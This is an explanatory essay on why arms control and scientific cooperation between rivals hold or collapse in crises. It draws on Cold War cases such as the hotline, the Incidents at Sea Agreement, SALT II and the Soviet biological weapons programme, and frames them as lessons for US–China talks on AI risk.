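# How Arms Control and Technical Cooperation Break Down in Geopolitical Crises, and What That Suggests for US–China Talks on AI Risk

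## How rivals limit weapons and share technology, and how such arrangements end

In arms control, states that may fight each other agree to limit their weapons or to follow rules of conduct and notification. Much of its modern history involves the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The two built up a body of nuclear agreements from the early 1960s onward, and since 2002 they have lost nearly all of them. New START, the last treaty that capped their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In the same year, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether those talks last will depend in part on what kind of arrangement they become, because some kinds of arrangement between rivals have proved more fragile than others.

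### What an arrangement costs and what it reveals

Weapons limits are the most demanding arrangements between rivals. Each state must forgo forces that its generals would like to have, and it needs a way to verify that the other side does the same. Satellites may be enough, but often each state must open its bases and records to its rival's inspectors. Under New START, each side could make eighteen on-site inspections a year, received updated data twice a year, and had a unique identifier for each of the other's missiles and heavy bombers, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law.

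States give up much less when they agree to a rule of conduct, such as announcing missile launches in advance or keeping their warships a certain distance apart. Neither side loses any weapons or reveals more than a date and a place, and each can usually see for itself whether the other is keeping its promise. They give up even less with a crisis channel, a standing line or procedure for urgent contact between governments or armed forces, because it reveals only what the caller chooses to send. But a channel doesn't restrain either side, and either can choose not to answer.

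Scientific exchange differs from the other arrangements. It doesn't require states to give up any weapons, but its whole purpose is to expose each side's work to the other. Researchers visit each other's laboratories, compare methods and get to know their counterparts. If the knowledge has military uses, a state may hand over something it cannot take back when relations worsen.

### Why inspections are so hard to agree

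Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, when both would be richer if they could negotiate the same outcome without them. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, some 2.2% of its output. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors look. Something must make states unwilling to do that.

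Their model has two states: a host, which could arm and whose territory would be inspected, and an inspector, which monitors it. Without a deal, the host arms because new weapons will win it better terms in their dispute. The inspector tolerates this, arms in response, or attacks. Under a deal, the host doesn't arm, and the inspector offers it better terms than the host would get if the deal collapsed.

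The host will comply only if cheating looks unprofitable, so the chance of detection has to be high enough. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. A weapon that a state can build quickly and that would shift the balance of power needs closer monitoring. Sometimes spies and satellites are enough, and the two states can make a "closed deal" without inspectors. The standard example is large warships between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, typically in the open, and the Washington and London naval treaties had no inspections. Civil aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and the same powers never agreed to limit air forces.

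Where outside observation falls short, the host must let inspectors in, which makes an "open deal". If inspectors could learn whether the host was cheating and nothing else, some deal would always be available, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a host that cheats ends up where it would have been with no deal, because the inspector sees it arming at once and reacts as it would have anyway. Neither side takes a military risk by trying a deal, and both save the cost of arming for as long as it lasts.

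Real inspectors learn more than that. A visit to check one hangar may reveal the layout of the base and the condition of the other weapons on it. The security requirement is that this knowledge must not help the inspecting state so much that attacking, or racing ahead in arms, becomes better for it than keeping the deal. Otherwise, the host cannot safely let inspectors in. More inspection makes the transparency requirement easier to meet and the security requirement harder, and there may be no level of inspection that meets both.

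For example, suppose that keeping the deal is worth 10 to each state. A host that cheats gets 30 if undetected and nothing if caught. Satellites alone catch cheating 20% of the time, and each yearly inspection adds 2 percentage points. The inspecting state would get 2 by breaking the deal and attacking with no inside knowledge, and each inspection adds 0.5 to that.

| Inspections a year | Chance of detection | Value of cheating to the host | Value of attacking to the inspector |
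|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24 | 2 |
| 10 | 40% | 18 | 7 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 80% | 6 | 17 |

For the deal to hold, both of the right-hand columns must be 10 or less in the same row, and they never are. It takes at least 24 inspections to deter the host, and anything above 16 tempts the inspector to attack. Nor can one state buy the other's consent with part of its own share. The deal produces 20 in total, and even at 40 inspections, where detection is certain, the inspector alone would want 22. (The real model runs over many rounds, and also lets the host expel the inspectors and arm openly.)

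A deal becomes possible if better procedures halve what each visit reveals. The inspector then keeps to the deal at up to 32 inspections, so any number from 24 to 32 will work. Something similar happened before the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. Its officials turned to narrower visits, plus a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A deal is also possible if satellites alone catch 70% of cheating, because the two states then need no inspections. That is roughly how Coe and Vaynman explain why SALT I, the US–Soviet missile accord, was reached in 1972 after a similar proposal had failed in 1964.

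Their grimmest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office charged with hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Opening that office to inspectors would have shown them that the weapons were gone, but also how to reach Saddam. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

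This account explains why agreements are rare better than it explains why they end. The interwar naval limits easily met the transparency requirement, but Germany and Japan abandoned them anyway once their politics changed, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. Still, the two requirements should continue to apply after an agreement is signed. A new weapon that is easier to hide, or an inspecting state that becomes more aggressive, can undo a bargain that was sound when it was made.

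### Five ways of ending

A state can withdraw from a treaty by using its exit clause, usually after a fixed period of notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty this way in 2002. A state can also suspend a treaty, which means it stops carrying out the treaty without leaving it. Russia did this in 2007 with the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. The United States does not recognise that suspension, but this refusal has made no material difference to Russian actions, according to Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023). A treaty can also expire, which requires no decision. New START had a ten-year term from February 2011, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The parties extended it by five years, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

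The other two endings are harder to date. In a hidden breach, a state stays in the treaty and secretly does what the treaty forbids, as the Soviet Union did after it joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The agreement can appear to work for years. In disuse, nobody leaves and nothing lapses, but the meetings stop. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) treated disuse as a possible factual cause of a treaty's end, but based the end in law on the parties' consent to abandon the treaty, implied by their conduct. New START's consultative commission is a close example, though an imperfect one because the meetings stopped when one side refused to hold them. The commission was due to meet at least twice a year, but Russia called off the session of November 2022 and would not set another date. Informal dialogues are probably the most exposed to disuse,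 since they seldom have an exit clause that anyone would need to invoke.

### The "supreme interests" clause

Most nuclear treaties have similar withdrawal clauses. The ABM Treaty allowed a party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter had "jeopardized its supreme interests" (U.S. Department of Justice memorandum, 2009).

This vague phrase began partly as a tactful way to avoid mentioning China. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, trace it to the 1963 Moscow talks on banning nuclear tests above ground. The American and British negotiators brought a draft that listed specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty. They had in mind China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister,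 Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could drop obligations that ran against its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China's future actions. The two sides settled on the general phrase as a compromise.

Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the NPT, stress that its drafters then tightened the formula. A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice to the UN Security Council as well as to the other parties, and must state its reasons. When North Korea withdrew in 2003, it relied on reasons it had first given ten years earlier, citing a US–South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of nuclear inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev think neither had much to do with the treaty's subject matter. The Council did not act to restrain the withdrawal, partly because China would probably have vetoed an order.

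So the clause does little more than delay a withdrawal and require an explanation. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Ahlström examined the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and North Korea's from the NPT. He found neither state's reasons persuasive, saw no sign that the duty to explain had moderated either of them, and noted that neither suffered for leaving. Some treaties omit the formula. The US–Russian Moscow Treaty of 2002, whose text Outlook India printed, let either side leave on three months' written notice, with no mention of supreme interests.

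### What treaty law allows after a breach

The general rules for ending treaties are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Russia is a party to it; the United States has signed but never ratified it. Under Article 60, a breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part, but does not end it automatically. The party seeking to do so must notify the state in breach, give its reasons, and normally wait three months for objections. If it knows of the breach but carries on as before, it can lose the right to terminate or suspend the treaty on that ground. During a suspension, both parties must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

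A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but Article 62 makes this hard. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining duties.

Russia used both arguments when it suspended New START in 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data as a countermeasure, a proportionate and reversible step to push the other side back into compliance. No judge settled the dispute. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student commentary in the Fordham International Law Journal, points out that the Convention sets no limit on how long a suspension may last or how much of a treaty it may disable. A state can therefore remain in a treaty for years after the inspections that gave it value have stopped.

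### Linkage and insulation

Rivals can make cooperation on one matter depend on behaviour in another (linkage), or keep it going whatever happens in the wider relationship (insulation). Treaty law tends to favour insulation. Under Article 63 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty survives even a complete break in diplomatic relations, unless those relations are indispensable for carrying it out. The usual exit clause also tends to favour insulation, because it allows withdrawal only over extraordinary events that concern the treaty's subject.

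Governments face no such constraint when they decide whether to talk. In June 2023 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered Russia nuclear talks without waiting to settle the two countries' other differences. Russian officials answered that arms control "cannot be isolated" from the general geopolitical and military context, and in December Moscow formally refused, citing NATO and the war in Ukraine (Flatoff and Kimball, *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, 2024). *Against Compartmentalization* (2023), from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, called the American proposal a bad idea when bilateral relations no longer existed.

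The American case for insulating arms talks from other disputes is that nuclear risks persist even without a peace settlement. The Russian case for linking them is about bargaining as well as principle. If arms talks are one of the few things an adversary still wants, a state that grants them without getting anything in return loses leverage. Linkage is also easier to carry out, because one government can impose it alone, while insulation needs both to agree.

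### States outside the agreement

A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, but that state can still affect the treaty's value.

If two states limit each other to 1,500 warheads while a third has 200, and the third then builds up to 1,500, the treaty can stop suiting one party even though both still comply with it. A party that counts the third state as an enemy now faces 3,000 warheads with 1,500 of its own, so the cap that used to protect it now holds it back. For a party on good terms with the third state, the cap has become more valuable, because it limits the adversary but not the third state. The first party wants a higher limit or a third signature, while the other is content with the existing treaty.

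How much the total matters depends on what a government wants its warheads for. One that plans to destroy its enemies' missiles on the ground will care a great deal about the total, while one that wants only to be sure of striking back after an attack may care little. American officials have treated the total as relevant. Sullivan said in 2023 that the limits the United States could accept with Russia would depend on the scale of China's build-up. The third state has little reason to sign while it is still building, since a cap at its current level would keep it below the other two.

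## Contacts that outlasted the crises of the Cold War, 1962–1985

For more than twenty years after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide in each new dispute which of their contacts to keep. Several arrangements that began when relations were tense survived periods of even greater tension. Others that seemed just as harmless, such as an agreement on civil space research, ended in the early 1980s.

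### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended.

In July 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union proposed better communication between heads of government, but only as an inseparable part of its plan for general disarmament, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. An American working paper of 12 December treated the idea separately and suggested that governments could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time. Moscow accepted the following April, to Washington's surprise. In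 June 1963 the two countries signed their first bilateral arms control agreement, which they reached by no longer tying the direct line to general disarmament. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward", and a teletype link opened on 30 August.

Simon and Simon note in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages during the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and that Moscow started most of the exchanges. Washington used the line to explain fleet movements that might have looked hostile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. But on 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Premier Alexei Kosygin warned President Lyndon Johnson of a clash that could end in "a grave catastrophe". Johnson answered by sending the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller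 judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, though Kosygin could have sent the same threat by a slower route. Neither government had used the line in the tense weeks before the war.

President Jimmy Carter contacted the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev over the hotline six times. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, find that each time Carter broke at least one of the line's understood rules. Leaders were supposed to use it privately, in emergencies, and to seek a cooperative solution. Brezhnev at first objected only indirectly, then began to reply in kind. Carter later described the message about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as the toughest of his presidency. The link survived, but Simon and Simon argue that its norms had eroded, and that such a channel can survive repeated misuse if the leader misusing it soon leaves office. They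 rely partly on inferring emotions from diplomatic messages, so their evidence is stronger on who broke the practical rules than on trust.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to improve their hotline even as their relations deteriorated. Talks on adding fax machines opened in Moscow in August 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and in November the Soviet delegation walked out of negotiations on medium-range missiles. The fax negotiators met again in January, April and July 1984 and then signed an agreement, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of it. The United States supplied the fax machines and encryption devices, and the Soviet Union paid for its own set.

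### Locks against unauthorised use

A few months before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy ordered "permissive links" for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). A permissive link is a coded lock that prevents the soldiers who hold a weapon from setting it off until a higher authority releases the code.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since a warhead fired by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one fired on orders. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the approach in a public speech at Ann Arbor, and officials passed the idea to Soviet counterparts. They withheld the engineering details, which might have shown an adversary how to defeat the locks or how the weapons worked.

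It is hard to say how much this influenced Soviet practice. Kramer (1995) argues in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that Moscow had its own reasons to tighten control after sending nuclear weapons to Cuba. Neither government could revoke the disclosure in a later quarrel, which gave it one advantage over the hotline.

### Smallpox

By the early 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no smallpox at home. Compulsory vaccination began in 1919, and Soviet doctors had eliminated the disease by 1936, according to the Russian account in *40 Years without Smallpox*. In 1953, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating smallpox everywhere. The United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union, which had left the WHO, said nothing, according to the Science History Institute's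 *Political Ills*.

When the Soviet Union returned to the WHO, it took up the idea of a worldwide campaign against smallpox. Its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed one at the organisation's annual assembly in Minneapolis in May 1958. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* connects the visit, the first by a Soviet delegation to the assembly since the WHO was founded ten years earlier, with Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence". The Soviet Union also offered freeze-dried vaccine, which keeps in hot climates.

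Little happened for eight years, because the WHO had few staff and little money for the work. According to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview with the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, the WHO's malaria campaign was absorbing a fifth or more of its funds and going badly, and by 1966 the WHO's director-general doubted that anyone could eradicate any disease. The assembly nevertheless endorsed an intensified smallpox programme, which began in 1967 with Henderson in charge. President Johnson backed the work in West and Central Africa. The United States provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine, well over a billion doses. The campaign eradicated smallpox in 1977, and the WHO certified the eradication in 1980.

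*Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives three reasons for the campaign's success: the WHO acted as go-between, eradication suited each superpower's own interests, and health experts were able to work together. Because the WHO acted as go-between, Soviet vaccine and American money could go into the same campaign without a treaty between the two governments, so neither had a bilateral agreement to cancel in retaliation against the other. The campaign continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. However, it ended two years before the invasion of Afghanistan, so it was not tested during the worst years.

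### A summit two weeks after the mines

A Soviet leader had cancelled diplomacy over an American provocation before, in 1960, when the Paris summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, drawing on the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, blames the collapse less on the flight than on President Eisenhower's public display of American spying power, which humiliated Khrushchev.

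In 1972 the provocation was at least as great. At the end of March, North Vietnam launched a major offensive with Soviet-supplied arms. On 8 May, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong and other North Vietnamese ports, the main route for Soviet supplies. Soviet merchant ships were in Haiphong harbour, and American bombing had already damaged several in April. Nixon was due in Moscow on 22 May, and the White House thought the Soviets might well cancel the visit.

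Soviet leaders protested but let the summit go ahead. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote in a memoir that some of them wanted to cancel, but the majority did not want to give Hanoi a veto over Soviet relations with the United States. The West German parliament was also due to vote on 17 May on a treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders. Moscow had sought such a treaty for years, and a sudden crisis could have helped its opponents. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, so cancelling also risked pushing the Americans closer to China.

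By 1972 the Soviet Union was close to nuclear parity, and an arms agreement would formally recognise that status. At their summit in Moscow that year, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The summit produced nearly a dozen agreements, including one on civil space research and another on the behaviour of warships. Moscow had sacrificed very little for North Vietnam, but it continued to arm the country.

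### Rules for warships

Through the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and their aircraft staged mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber making passes at an American carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks that spring, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970.

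The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 governs how ships and aircraft behave but does not limit weapons. According to FAS, ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations, and keep a safe distance when spying on it. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards each other or shine lights on each other's bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything dangerous it plans to do at sea. Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two sides meet every year to review how the rules are working.

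The historian Richard Moss writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused. The two sides reached a deal only because the Soviets gave way, with a promise that they could raise the matter again.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from about a hundred a year to forty within two years of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, takes the figures from an article by a retired admiral and doesn't define an incident, so they are better evidence that incidents fell than of how far. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement with China, which makes this praise for the US–Soviet one more persuasive. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean,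 and no serious incident occurred between them.

The first annual review, in Washington in May 1973, began with an airline losing the Soviet delegation's luggage. Asked where it was, the American admiral, J. P. Weinel, falsely replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral later told people how honest Weinel was. Winkler (2016) tells this story in *Trust Began with a Lie* and reports that the meeting extended the agreement to cover merchant ships.

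The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan strained these meetings. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon lawyer, objected that the Soviets might then declare the accord breached and demand a renegotiation. He also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) reports that Cifrino prevailed.

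The American delegation went but turned down the lavish entertainments outside the capital. Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

The agreement worked again after the KAL 007 shootdown, when Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed procedure, and the harassment stopped. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the accord because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the reviews became the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces as relations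 worsened, and officers used them to raise other concerns.

In 1985 an outside dispute finally stopped a review of the agreement. In March a Soviet sentry in East Germany had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. In protest, the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, removed every social event from the review's programme, over the Navy's objections and without consulting the secretary of state. The Soviets cancelled the review, though the agreement stayed in force. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed Weinberger for provoking a predictable reaction. In 1980 the Americans had still accepted a dinner and held a reception in return, which may be why Soviet officers took part in that year's review despite their complaints.

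### What the two sides cut

The best-known product of the 1972 space agreement was Apollo–Soyuz. On 17 July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and the crews visited each other's cabins. The engineers needed a docking mechanism that either craft could use. They also needed an airlock between the two, because Apollo's cabin held almost pure oxygen at low pressure and Soyuz's held something closer to ordinary air. Crews and engineers spent long periods in each other's country, but no second joint flight followed.

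After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration punished the Soviet Union by letting exchange agreements expire, including the one on space in May 1982. But American, Soviet, Canadian and French engineers kept working on a satellite system to detect distress beacons. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite for the system that June, and by September the satellite had helped rescuers find the survivors of a plane crash in Canada.

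The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, opened in 1972 so that researchers from East and West could study problems such as energy and food supply together. The US government, which had contributed a few million dollars a year, stopped paying at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took over the US membership and raised the money elsewhere.

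The United States kept within the limits of SALT II for years, although the treaty never entered into force. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It set a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, to fall later to 2,250. The treaty was already in difficulty in the Senate when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which it never held. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he promised not to undercut it so long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In 1985 he decided to dismantle an older missile submarine to make room under the limits for a new one. The United States accused the Soviet Union of several violations, which the Soviet Union denied. The treaty would have expired in December 1985 even if it had entered into force. In May 1986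 Reagan announced that SALT would no longer govern American decisions, and that November the United States exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

The Geneva talks on medium-range weapons in Europe broke down over the stationing of new American missiles there. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a biography of Paul Nitze, describes how he led the American side from the autumn of 1981. On 23 November 1983, the day after the West German parliament approved the stationing of the missiles, the Soviet delegation left. In December, Moscow also declined to set a date for further talks on long-range weapons. It maintained that it could not negotiate about the new missiles while the Americans were installing them, and that they would have to be removed first.

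The walkout didn't stop the deployment, and it left Moscow without a forum to contest Reagan's plan for missile defences, some of them in space, which increasingly worried Soviet leaders. In January 1985 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to new talks on nuclear and space weapons. The talks began in March, with the American missiles still in place. Because they were formally new and included space weapons, Moscow could return without openly dropping its condition.

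### Insulated, or cheap to keep?

| Arrangement | What it cost to keep | Hardest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Equipment and operators | Afghanistan; the crisis of 1983 | Kept and upgraded |
| Incidents at Sea | Some freedom of manoeuvre | Afghanistan; KAL 007; the Nicholson killing | Kept; 1985 review cancelled |
| Smallpox campaign | Money and vaccine | Vietnam; Czechoslovakia | Completed |
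| Civil space agreement | Money; some exposure of technology | Martial law in Poland | Lapsed in 1982 |
| IIASA | A few million dollars a year | The chill of the early 1980s | US government left; private funds replaced it |
| SALT II limits | Weapons forgone | Afghanistan | Never ratified; largely observed until 1986 |
| Missile talks | Very little | New missiles in Europe | Broken off in 1983, replaced in 1985 |

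Whether a contact survived seems to have depended more on what each government stood to lose by ending it than on how little it demanded. Otherwise, IIASA should have been among the last to go and the SALT II limits among the first. Without the naval rules, American captains would have faced more collisions. Without the SALT II ceilings, the Soviet Union, whose missile production lines were already running, could have added weapons faster than the United States in the short term. Ending the space agreement or the payments to IIASA did the United States no such immediate harm and showed its displeasure publicly. Ending cooperation that demands little can be a convenient sanction for that reason.

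Politics still affected the contacts that survived. Carter used the hotline to condemn the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Pentagon showed its anger over the invasion by restricting the naval delegation's sightseeing. Both governments let the dispute affect the tone and incidental parts of a contact while protecting its core, until Weinberger cut too much. An Air University (US Air Force) review of Winkler's later book argues that navies cooperated partly because of political tension. That explanation fits the naval agreement well, since its procedures made a violation a reason to meet. It fits a space flight or a research institute less well, because neither has a comparable use in a crisis.

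The smallpox campaign and Apollo–Soyuz are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Both had finished by 1977, before either government had tried to punish the other by cutting off scientific exchange on a large scale.

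## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme and a ban without inspections, 1972 to the present

While the Soviet Union was supplying vaccine for the smallpox campaign, it was also expanding a secret biological weapons programme. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, promising not to make such weapons, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* dates the start of a massive expansion to the same time. The programme continued in Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, at least into the 1990s.

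### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention came into force in 1975. Each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers equipment designed to deliver them in war. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms or set permitted quantities. Vaccine factories have to grow dangerous germs, and laboratories have to test treatments against them. Whether a culture is lawful therefore depends on whether its owner means to prevent disease or cause it.

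An arms inspector can measure a missile, but in a biological laboratory the inspector would have to infer the staff's intentions from clues such as whether the plant's capacity matches its stated products, who pays for it and why soldiers guard it. A state can also keep a lawful laboratory ready for unlawful work, and the building will look the same until that work begins.

The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after officials concluded that they added little to the strength of a nuclear power, so the United States was going to disarm whatever Moscow did. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its soil. A British draft of 1969 would have had the UN secretary-general investigate reports that a state had used biological weapons, but the final text left this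 out. Instead, a party that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington could accept these terms because it thought it would lose little if Moscow cheated. The convention now has 189 parties and still no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

### A civilian front

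The main history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), which draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents. Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that only a handful of primary sources had been available before, many of them flawed, from a programme that limited what its own staff knew about each other's work.

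The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. By the 1970s the Defence Ministry had its own institutes in Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. In the early 1970s the leadership added a second branch, Biopreparat. Officially it was a civilian organisation in the microbiological industry, and it did make medical products. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how it also ran a top-secret programme, code-named Ferment, to bring modern genetics into weapons work. Generals headed Biopreparat, and the Defence Ministry set its military tasks.

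Biopreparat's main research centres were in Obolensk (south of Moscow), Koltsovo (in Siberia) and Leningrad, and it had a large plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Up to 65,000 people worked in the civilian and military programmes, according to one review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book.

Biopreparat's civilian front let it recruit scientists who would not have joined an army institute, buy equipment abroad and explain buildings that American satellites photographed. The convention made the disguise easier because it allowed the work that Biopreparat pretended to do.

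### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. The city had a military microbiology institute in a closed area known as Compound 19. American officials came to suspect that spores had escaped from the institute, and in March 1980 they asked the Soviet government for an explanation. It replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which was somewhat plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region.

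Washington never took the case to the Security Council. It also weakened its credibility in 1981 by accusing Soviet allies in South-East Asia of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain". The samples turned out to be largely bee droppings.

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had done most to discredit the yellow rain charge, was also sceptical of the charge about Sverdlovsk. Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988 to argue that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and Meselson found this plausible. The newsletter issue that carried his *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that year also included an appeal for both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

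The evidence changed once outsiders could work in the city. Two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported that the victims had inhaled the spores, whereas contaminated meat would normally have infected the gut or the skin.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues then tried to establish where the spores had come from (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, they began with a government list of 68 people who had died, which officials had compiled to compensate families. They added the pathologists' notes, hospital lists, names on gravestones and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

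They mapped where the patients had lived and worked in early April 1979. Most locations fell within a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Several patients who lived outside the strip had attended a military reserve course there that week.

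Bad meat could not easily have produced this pattern, since shoppers would have carried it home in every direction. Meselson told The Moscow Times, in *Anthrax probe points to military lab*, that this was "definitive proof". It proved that spores had escaped from the military site, but could not by itself prove a breach of the convention, because a vaccine laboratory might also have had an accident.

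Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged as Russian president in 1992 that military work had caused the deaths. The cause is still treated as an open question in Russia, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

### The defectors

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Western intelligence had suspected the military institutes for years but had badly underestimated the civilian branch, which Pasechnik could describe firsthand.

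American and British leaders protested to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. They were also negotiating with him over German unification and cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, and a public accusation could have damaged those talks or strengthened his opponents at home. Their restraint insulated the talks from the dispute over biological weapons, but it also spared Moscow public pressure over a treaty it was breaking.

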